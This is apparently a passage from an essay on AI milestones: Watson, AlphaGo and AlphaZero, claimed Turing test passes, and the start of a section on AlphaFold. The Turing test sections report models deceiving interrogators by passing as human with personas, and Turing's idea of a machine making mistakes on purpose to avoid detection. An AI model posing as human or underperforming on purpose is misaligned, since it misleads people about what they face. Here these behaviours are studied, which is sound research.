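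Researchers in AI and nearby fields disagreed about Watson's significance. When a reader asked Aaronson whether Watson had changed his pessimistic view of human-like AI, he said it had, and cut his estimate from 5,000 years to 4,000, adding that he had made up both numbers. His serious reason was that if nobody could have built Watson in 2000 for lack of computing power, then progress on language may have depended on bigger machines rather than a theory of the brain. He also found great scepticism at MIT about whether Watson was a general question-answering system. One of his commenters knew an AI researcher who considered Watson a huge step in a "profoundly wrong and uninteresting research direction". In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the AI researcher Bart Selman called successes like Watson "both exciting and somewhat concerning". Murdock and Tesauro, who worked on Watson, made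 a bold forecast, though not about general AI. They thought it plausible that within a decade computers would beat people at virtually any factual question.

### From the quiz to the hospital

IBM's spending changed far more than anyone's forecasts did. In February 2013, according to Encyclopedia.pub, the company announced Watson's first commercial use, helping to decide whether to authorise lung cancer treatments at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, together with the insurer WellPoint. The head of the Watson business said that 90% of the nurses who used it followed its guidance. That figure measures the nurses' trust in Watson, not its accuracy. In January 2014 IBM created a separate Watson Group and promised to invest $1 billion in it, and later sold Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment.

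The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which started work on a Watson-based advisory system in 2012. The project stopped in 2016, before the system had entered regular use with patients, and University of Texas auditors put its cost at about $62 million. The auditors reviewed contracts and payments and did not assess the quality of the system's advice. The hospital had also switched to a new system of patient records during the project, so Watson's technology was not the only reason for the failure. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of Watson Health, its medical business, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Much of what it sold had come from companies IBM had bought and had little to do with the Watson that played Jeopardy!

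IBM knew early on that medicine would be different from a quiz show. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a slide presentation, describes a trial of the unmodified quiz system on 188 questions from a doctors' quiz. These questions were still close to *Jeopardy!* clues, since they listed the defining signs of a disease and asked for its name. According to the slides, Watson would next have to work from a patient's entire, possibly incomplete record, ask follow-up questions, and show its evidence as well as its answer.

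Those additions amount to a large part of a doctor's job. A quiz clue contains enough information to identify one answer, which is usually in a reference book. A patient's record may leave out the fact that matters, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment, so thousands of cases with agreed answers are hard to collect for training a system. Watson could also skip clues in the quiz. At its 2010 level, it would get about 60 of every 100 clues right and 10 or 11 wrong, and skip the rest. That is good enough to win a game, but the cases it would skip are probably the ones on which a doctor most wants help. Murdock and Tesauro also foresaw that a tool that gives correct answers is not much use if it cannot convince the people it is advising.

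No survey seems to have measured trust in AI demonstrations before and after these failures. Some people were suspicious from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM's Watson on 'Jeopardy'* (2011) reports that readers called the broadcasts an infomercial for IBM. The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* describes years of wavering between the views that AI is magic and that it just doesn't work, and finds both views in the original match. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the history of the business.

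### Two surveys from 2011

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, report a poll they took on 16 January 2011, a month before the broadcasts, at a conference run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked when machines might be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median dates from the 35 people who replied were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Their median probability that Watson would win was 64.5%. One of them wrote that Watson had already won, and Sandberg and Bostrom assumed this person was thinking of a practice match. But IBM had recorded the real match on 14 January, so the respondent was right, perhaps by accident.

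Respondents to the poll also named milestones that would make human-level machines likely within five years. These included matching the intelligence of a rat or a toddler, passing a Turing test and winning an Oxford Union-style debate, but nobody named winning a quiz show. Any respondent who was unimpressed by Watson's win in February was therefore not raising their standard after the fact.

After a conference on general AI later that year, the writer James Barrat and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel polled participants by email (Mills, *AGI-11 survey*). Nearly half of the 60 who replied expected general AI before 2030. In the January poll, nobody had put the 50% date before 2030, and three-quarters had put it at 2040 or later.

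The two polls are too different to credit Watson with the gap between their results. Philosophers and academics from many fields answered the January poll, while the later conference attracted people who were trying to build general AI and had reason to be optimistic about it. Barrat and Goertzel also let each person define general AI and choose from a few broad periods. The results on risk are also hard to compare. About 85% of the later group agreed, on a true-or-false question, that general AI would be good for humanity, whereas many people in the January poll had given substantial probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

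A fairer comparison is between surveys from the same conference series before and after Watson's win. In 2009, 21 participants gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists a 2012 poll that asked 72 people about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their median was also 2040.

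## Go: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one at Go. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. Go is a board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

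### Why Go came after chess

After Deep Blue won at chess, Go became the next test. Eleven weeks after that match, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) said a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

One obstacle was the number of moves a player can choose from, about 35 in chess and about 200 in Go. By the newspaper's figures, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need four or five minutes for a well-pruned search 14 half-moves deep in chess, and a year and a half for a search of the same depth in Go.

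A search has to end by scoring positions, and nobody knew how to score a position in Go, so a faster computer would not have been enough. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but in Go all the stones are alike, and a single new one can turn a player's large surrounding structure into a captive. Experts judge by eye whether a group of stones is "alive", meaning that the opponent can never capture it. David Fotland wrote one of the strongest programs of the 1990s and gave it some 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas by hand. He called brute-force search worthless for Go and said that a program would have to "play smart like a person". The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

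Fotland still believed in 2002 that a strong Go program would teach programmers more about human-like thinking than a strong chess program would, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002). This claim was more modest than Hofstadter's claim that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. Fotland tied Go to one human ability, recognizing patterns, and turned out to be largely right about that.

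### Forecasts of another decade

By the early 2010s Go programs had reached the level of strong amateurs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks of advanced AI, Bostrom noted that they were improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, a leading program, also suggested about ten years in 2014. Bostrom's extrapolation did not allow for the discovery of a much better method.

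In 2007, one of Deep Blue's designers predicted that a machine using brute force would play Go at champion level within ten years. AlphaGo met that deadline, but with a different method. Go players had thought it would take a few generations, according to Park Chi-moon, vice president of the Korean Baduk Association (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go).

In October 2015 AlphaGo played the European champion, Fan Hui, in private and won 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 and challenged Lee.

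Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. He had judged from the October games that AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was, and he thought it had not had enough time to improve, though he was much less sure about a match a year or two later. On the eve of the match he was a little less confident. Yoon (2016), in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*, quotes him as saying that the algorithm might imitate human intuition to some extent, so he might lose a game if he made a human mistake. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

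### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo handled both obstacles with neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The policy network reduces the number of moves to search, and the value network lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

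DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. The best previous result was 44%.

DeepMind wanted the network to win rather than imitate, so it had a copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

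Self-play also produced the training data for the value network. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but have the same result, so a network trained on whole games memorised the results. DeepMind solved this by taking 30 million positions, each from a different game.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the game by running many simulations. At each step of a simulation it picks the move with the highest total of

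Q + P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The second term is a bonus for moves that look natural but that the search has rarely tried. (The program also multiplies the bonus by a factor, left out here.) With invented numbers:

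| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The next simulation tries B. Suppose it reaches a new position that the value network scores at +0.4. AlphaGo also plays the game out from there, using a much cruder program that picks each move in two millionths of a second. It loses that game, which counts as −1, and averages the two scores to get −0.3. B's average over three visits falls to 0.03 and its total to about 0.11, so the following simulation tries A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

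The network trained to imitate people worked better in this search than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider more varied good moves, while self-play training favors the single best one.

### The match and move 37

AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth and lost a close fifth after 280 moves. Google admitted in a blog post that the result had surprised everyone, including its own team.

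The most famous move was AlphaGo's 37th in game 2. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In the table above, move 37 would be like C with an even smaller P. The policy network gave AlphaGo almost no reason to try it, so AlphaGo must have chosen it because it did well in the simulations that included it.

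Google estimated that Lee's 78th move in game 4, which won him the game, was just as unlikely. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, plausibly because its search had spent very little time on such an improbable move.

Kasparov had also seen a new kind of intelligence in his opponent, but in the disputed 1997 game he was largely misreading an ordinary search. The Go professionals had better reason to be impressed, because they could use what they saw. Hassabis's match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), quotes one of the commentators as saying that people had begun to rethink moves they had previously considered bad.

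### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had relied heavily on imitating human players' moves. In October 2017 DeepMind removed that dependence with AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began by playing at random. A single network proposed moves and predicted the winner. A tree search guided by the network chose better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, then repeated the cycle with the improved network. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo 100–0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

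AlphaGo Zero could produce its own practice material by playing millions of games, because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly and always determine who has won. Quanta Magazine (2017) said that freeing AI from human knowledge had removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become", but that is true only where a program can generate its own practice material.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It learned chess within hours and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Programmers had previously written a specialised program for each game. AlphaZero was the first to show that a program could be both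 general and strong, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games.

Most of the reasons for dismissing Deep Blue did not apply to AlphaZero. It searched far fewer positions than its rivals, and it had learned by itself how to score them. The best objection to Deep Blue was that it was narrow, and AlphaZero partly answered that by mastering chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but had to train a new network for each, and a network trained on Go could not play chess. The games also all have two players, fixed rules and no hidden information. AlphaZero's success did not address Searle's objection about understanding.

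The method did later prove useful outside games. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, a system for proving formal mathematical statements, as AlphaGo's most direct descendant.

### Government plans in South Korea and China

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI research over five years. Officials can hardly have designed the programme in two days, so the match probably influenced when they announced it, and perhaps how much they promised, more than whether they had a plan.

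The AI researcher and venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee called Lee Sedol's defeat China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science. He argued that this one event led China to put billions of dollars into AI research, according to a Computer History Museum article on the history of game-playing machines. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

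Some evidence supports the connection. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched the games live, and that a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on the social network Sina Weibo. In May 2017, less than two months before the plan appeared, AlphaGo also beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

But that argument rests mostly on timing, and two months is a short time to write a national strategy. The Chinese government had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, before AlphaGo beat any professional. The White House published its own strategy for AI research in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to act. Kai-Fu Lee also had a professional interest in a dramatic story about Chinese AI. AlphaGo may well have made it easier to win support for AI from ministers and the public,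 but the evidence does not show that China would have spent much less without it.

Ordinary people's beliefs are harder to establish. Sales of Go boards rose sharply in Korea, which shows interest in the game but not what people thought about machines. No pollster in either country seems to have asked the public the same questions about AI before and after the match.

### How experts reacted

AI researchers changed their minds about Go. Two months before Lee's defeat, Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, collected reactions to AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had not expected the win so soon, and that the techniques seemed general enough for uses beyond games. Bart Selman considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in methods than Deep Blue, though Deep Blue had beaten a stronger human. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook,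 was no longer confident that humans would stay ahead at Go for long. None of them gave a date for general AI, so their reactions don't show whether they changed their forecasts for it too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that month that AlphaGo's victory, unlike Deep Blue's, was a sign that little time remained before general AI.

The speed of the final improvement worried others. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* uses Go to argue that AI could move through the range of human ability with little warning. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015 no program had won an even game against a professional, but six months later one beat Lee.

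How quickly programs overtook humans at Go depends on the starting point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best professionals. They took decades to pass through the amateur ranks but only months to pass through the professional ranks, so someone who watched only for the first win over a professional would have had very little notice before programs surpassed the best players.

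Part of the jump may also have come from money and hardware, which a trend based on small teams would not capture. DeepMind ran the multi-machine version of AlphaGo on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and it won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. By Silver and colleagues' conversion, that advantage is roughly one amateur dan, or about a year of progress at the rate Bostrom had assumed. The extra hardware used during play therefore explains only a little of the surprise. There is no similar comparison for the computing used in training.

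Those who were less alarmed pointed to how unusual Go is. Every game ends with an undisputed winner, both players can see everything, and a program can practise millions of times at no risk. A doctor or a manager has none of these advantages. Google itself wrote after the match that it was "still a long way" from a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky for years, argued that a better tool for board games was weak evidence about general AI, which might need many different tools. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of intelligence one learning method can supply, and results from three board games could not settle the question.

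A survey a few weeks after the match suggests that AI researchers thought AlphaGo still lacked the human ability to learn Go from relatively few games. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when AI would be able to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life. The median forecast of the 42 people who answered was 17.6 years, or about 2034.

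The respondents were forecasting how soon a machine could learn Go from as little experience as a person needs, which was close to Hut's point in 1997 about the beginner with a few months' practice. Out of context, their answer looks absurd, as if they hadn't noticed that a machine had already won. They expected learning Go this way to take much longer than beating the best humans at the video game StarCraft 2, for which the median forecast was six years and the question set no limit on training. AlphaGo Zero did not pass the test either. It used no human games, but in its three days of training it played nearly five million games against itself, about a hundred times as many as Lee had played in his life.

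## Claimed passes of the Turing test, 2014 and 2025

Turing's test is harder to score than a game of chess or Go because he left out most of the rules, so people have disagreed about whether a machine has passed it. The 2014 claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed was weak. The 2025 claim for large language models (systems trained to predict text, which can then hold a conversation) was much stronger but seems to have caused less excitement.

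### Turing's game and the 30% mark

Turing started from a parlour game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In a later passage, a man also takes the woman's part. In the usual version today, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

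Turing's question compares two error rates and has no pass mark. The famous 30% figure comes from a forecast in the same paper. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. But random guessing is right half the time, so an interrogator who is right 70% of the time can still tell the difference fairly well.

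Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who has written a book on the Turing test, says in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Turing was predicting success at something much simpler than the test itself. He says ELIZA had arguably managed it about thirty-five years earlier than Turing predicted.

Turing also expected the machine to deceive its questioner by making mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets an answer that is off by 100.

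### Eugene Goostman

The University of Reading held its contest at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Five programs took part. Each of the 30 judges had five sessions of five minutes, chatting with a program and a person at the same time in each. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) attributed to Turing the rule that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time. Goostman fooled ten judges, or 33%, the fewest that could meet this rule.

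The judges had to say which of the two was the person, so if all 30 had guessed at random, 15 would have been wrong on average. Random guessing would produce ten or fewer mistakes only about 5% of the time. The judges probably did better than chance, but the sample is too small to tell how much better.

Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. One of its creators, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". The persona also excused his poor English. A persona like this lets a program fail to answer without losing points, and there is no obvious limit to how far a programmer can take it. Shieber recalls a parody, which he credits to John McCarthy, in which an electric typewriter just hums, whatever anyone types, and so perfectly imitates a patient who never responds.

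Kevin Warwick, who organised the contest, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. The first version of the university's announcement called the program a supercomputer. According to Knight Science Journalism, a site that reviewed science reporting, National Public Radio and the Washington Post reported the pass as fact.

Critics rejected the claim within days. On 9 June Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014) pointed out that Goostman was an ordinary scripted chatbot, and that another one, Cleverbot, had supposedly convinced 59% of its judges three years earlier. The Verge, a technology site, added the word "allegedly" to its headline that day. Shieber replied on 10 June. He later added an estimate from one of the judges, Luke Hunsberger, that there had been time for only four or five exchanges with each witness, because the system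 was slow and the five minutes covered both conversations.

Anyone could check the claim by talking to the program. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson first asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and Goostman said it couldn't choose right now. It also said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs. Aaronson may have used an older version than the judges did, and he already knew he was talking to a program. But a question about camels requires no expertise, and the judges could have asked one.

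Even people close to the event were not very impressed. Veselov commented, "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise". Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the judges, reported in Communications of the ACM that there was no big party at the Royal Society, and thought most people knew this was nothing like Deep Blue's win or Watson's.

### One witness or two

Researchers first gave language models a two-party form of the test, in which a judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Turing had described something similar, the game "with the player B omitted", as an oral examination to find out whether a student really understands a subject.

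In the two-party form, a machine's score means little without the score for real people, because a trusting judge may call almost everyone human. Jones and Bergen (2023) found in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that judges took the model GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, and real people in 66%. In the five-minute conversations reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. That title is a little too strong, because at those rates a judge who met GPT-4 and real people equally often would be right about 56% of the time, which is poor but above chance.

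The three-party form removes this problem because the judge must choose between a person and a machine. Their scores add up to 100%, so if judges cannot tell them apart, each scores 50%. This form is also harder for the machine, since the judge can compare it directly with a person. In earlier three-party tests, judges had spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

### The three-party study

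In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments whose first results they released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question two witnesses, one human and one machine, on a split screen. The interrogator then judged which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' replies according to the length of the messages, so that speed would not reveal which witness was the machine.

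Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it recent news and details that the human players would know. In the persona set, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The baselines were ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, which received only the basic instructions.

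The table gives the share of 1,023 games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

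The 2025 test included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were trying. If they had been guessing, every machine would have scored about 50%, and no one could have told whether a model's score came from its ability or from careless judging. Interrogators in both groups identified ELIZA as the machine much more often than they would have by chance. Goostman's 33% in 2014 was not far above ELIZA's score with the Prolific group.

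Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. That is more often than chance, so in a way they could tell the two apart but had the labels the wrong way round. Jones and Bergen accept that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but they answer that two real people would also differ in how human they seemed to a stranger.

The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's score in either group. For the same reason, GPT-4o's low score is weak evidence about progress between models, since it had reached 77% in a two-party test with a persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

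It is fair to ask whether the persona of a slangy young introvert repeats Goostman's trick. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a machine in a three-party test cannot win on excuses alone because it has to seem more human than the person it is compared with. The second reply is better but does not settle the matter, since Goostman also had human rivals. The scores are stronger evidence. Most judges were unconvinced by Goostman even though its persona excused its evasions, while the program playing the introvert beat actual students, whose average age was about 21, with other students as judges.

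Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. One of the better clues that a witness was a person was not knowing something that any AI should know. Turing's imagined machine, which made a deliberate mistake in addition, would have benefited from this.

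Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with conversations fixed at fifteen minutes instead of five. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 after OpenAI had withdrawn it, scored 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, all against Prolific participants. Interrogators still had no advantage over the two language models. GPT-5's lower score than GPT-4.5's might mean that extra time helps interrogators a little, or only that the persona suited GPT-4.5 better. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both the model and the time limit changed.

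### Why the weaker claim made more noise

Nobody seems to have counted the coverage of the two claims, so the contrast rests on impressions. One small sign of it is that The Week ran *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), its report on the published study, in a series called "Under the Radar".

The University of Reading's 2014 announcement gave reporters a claimed first, an anniversary, a famous venue and a chatbot that posed as a named boy. Paul Raeburn of Knight Science Journalism suspected that many reporters secretly wanted a machine to pass because it made a better story. The 2025 result was harder to tie to a single day, since GPT-4 had come close to a 50% pass rate in 2023 and the 2024 paper had already announced a pass of the two-party test. Many people had also formed their own opinion of chatbots by then. Of 66 people who signed up for a Finnish version of the test in May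 2026, 55 said they used language models.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that there would be a period of premature claims that a machine had passed the test, which knowledgeable people would debunk. He quotes this prediction in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014). He wrote that a machine would have "long since" passed by the time most people agreed that it had.

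### Objections that came before the pass

Critics of the 2025 result could say that the test measures deception, that people are too easy to fool, that stricter versions remain, or that passing was never enough to show intelligence. All of these objections were raised before a machine passed. If critics had thought of them only afterward, they would be a clear case of the AI effect.

The complaint about deception goes back at least to Weizenbaum's 1962 remark about counting fooled observers. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2013 that, to win, a machine has to invent an answer when someone asks how tall it is, and that winners relied on "bluster and misdirection". Shieber had compared chatbot contests to trying to achieve powered flight by jumping ever higher on a pogo stick. Jones now agrees with them, calling the test "a game about lying" for the models.

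The objection that passing the test is not enough to show that a machine thinks is older than the test itself. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that other people think either, and that we avoid the problem by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, supports Jefferson's position.

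Some people also wanted to replace the test long before it was passed. After Goostman, AI researchers planned a 2015 workshop called Beyond the Turing Test to design harder challenges. One would test whether a program could work out what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on common sense. Marcus proposed testing whether a program could watch any television show and answer questions about it. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) repeated the call for a new benchmark more than ten years later.

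Jones and Bergen did not change their standard after a model passed. They now describe the test as measuring humanlikeness more than intelligence, but they had already written in 2023, when their best model still scored below humans, that the test had known limits as a measure of intelligence and was more useful for studying deception.

The most informative reactions would come from people who had treated the test as a sign of general AI, as some respondents to the Oxford poll of January 2011 did. Nobody seems to have followed up to find out whether they thought the 2025 result counted. Participants in the 2009 conference survey gave a median date of 2040 for a pass. If the standard five-minute form counts, most of them predicted too late a date, though they may have had a harder test in mind.

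The experiments can't show whether the public thinks chatbots have minds. An interrogator who picks GPT-4.5 believes it is a person, and so assumes it has a mind. Measuring the ELIZA effect would require asking people about a system they know is a machine. In the three-party study, some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude and they didn't think an AI would be, which is the opposite of what Weizenbaum had feared.

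Warwick said in 2014 that a program able to pass for someone we trust was a "wake-up call to cybercrime", a fear that has little to do with general AI. The three-party study supports this fear much better than Goostman's poor evidence did, because after five minutes strangers tended to pick the model over a real person as the human. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably helped them to spot it.

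### The bet for 2029 and longer tests

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a strict version of the test by 2029, and the bet is still open. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). They took months to agree on the conditions, which *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out in full.

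Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must meet two conditions:

- at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human;
- its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people, after every judge has ranked all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3. Its median is 3, so it meets the second condition if two of the people have medians of 3 or lower. Ranking prevents a machine from winning merely because the judges are generous to everybody, as it could in the two-party form. A session must include at least three such trials, and a committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member settles the details. Kurzweil may call for an early session if he finds the money for it.

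After the Goostman result, Kurzweil refused to claim the stake in his bet, even though people were writing to congratulate him. He said that five minutes was too short and that presenting the chatbot as a child with weak English in effect restricted the conversation. He still thought the test, with the right rules, was the right way to assess human-level intelligence. By his own account, which he gave while he had a bet to defend, AI experts at a Stanford conference around 1999 had expected a pass to take hundreds of years, if it happened at all, but by 2014 his predicted date of 2029 was close to the median view.

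Kapor expected machines to fail because they lack an understanding of subtle human experiences and emotions. The evidence so far is mostly against him. In the three-party study, questions about human experiences were among the least effective at identifying the machine, probably because the models had been trained on a vast amount of writing about such experiences. But in a 2025 test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

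The longest recent games come from a Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), in which 36 people played in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit. The researchers expected judges to beat chance, since Finnish is scarce in training data and its spoken form differs a lot from the written one. To address the complaint about personas, they asked the model to write its own instructions. In the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Colloquial Finnish misled them most, because they took it as a sign of a human.

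The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions, so there was less conversation than the length of the games suggests. Segersven and Henttonen also counted any result that did not differ significantly from chance as a pass, which is easier to achieve with fewer players. With 36 players, the result is compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time.

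Machines do much worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took real English speakers for human 87% of the time and the best system 38% of the time. In Chinese, the figures were 70% for people and 37% for the best system. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest. Turing had deliberately excluded voices from his test. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger project, with 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems on conversation and other tasks, such as captioning pictures and estimating colours.

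None of these experiments meets the terms of the bet, which runs until the end of 2029. The bet was still open in October 2025. By then, 525 people had forecast on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus, and together they put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.

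## Protein structure: AlphaFold, 2020

In November 2020 DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, announced that its program AlphaFold had solved the problem of determining a protein's shape, which biologists had been working on for fifty years. Unlike playing chess or Go, answering quiz questions or holding a conversation, this is something nobody can do just by thinking. Hardly anyone had named solving it in advance as a sign of general AI, so it is a milestone only in a loose sense.

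### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape takes laboratory work. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that this work takes months or years for a single protein and costs perhaps $100,000. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), databases then held 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures.

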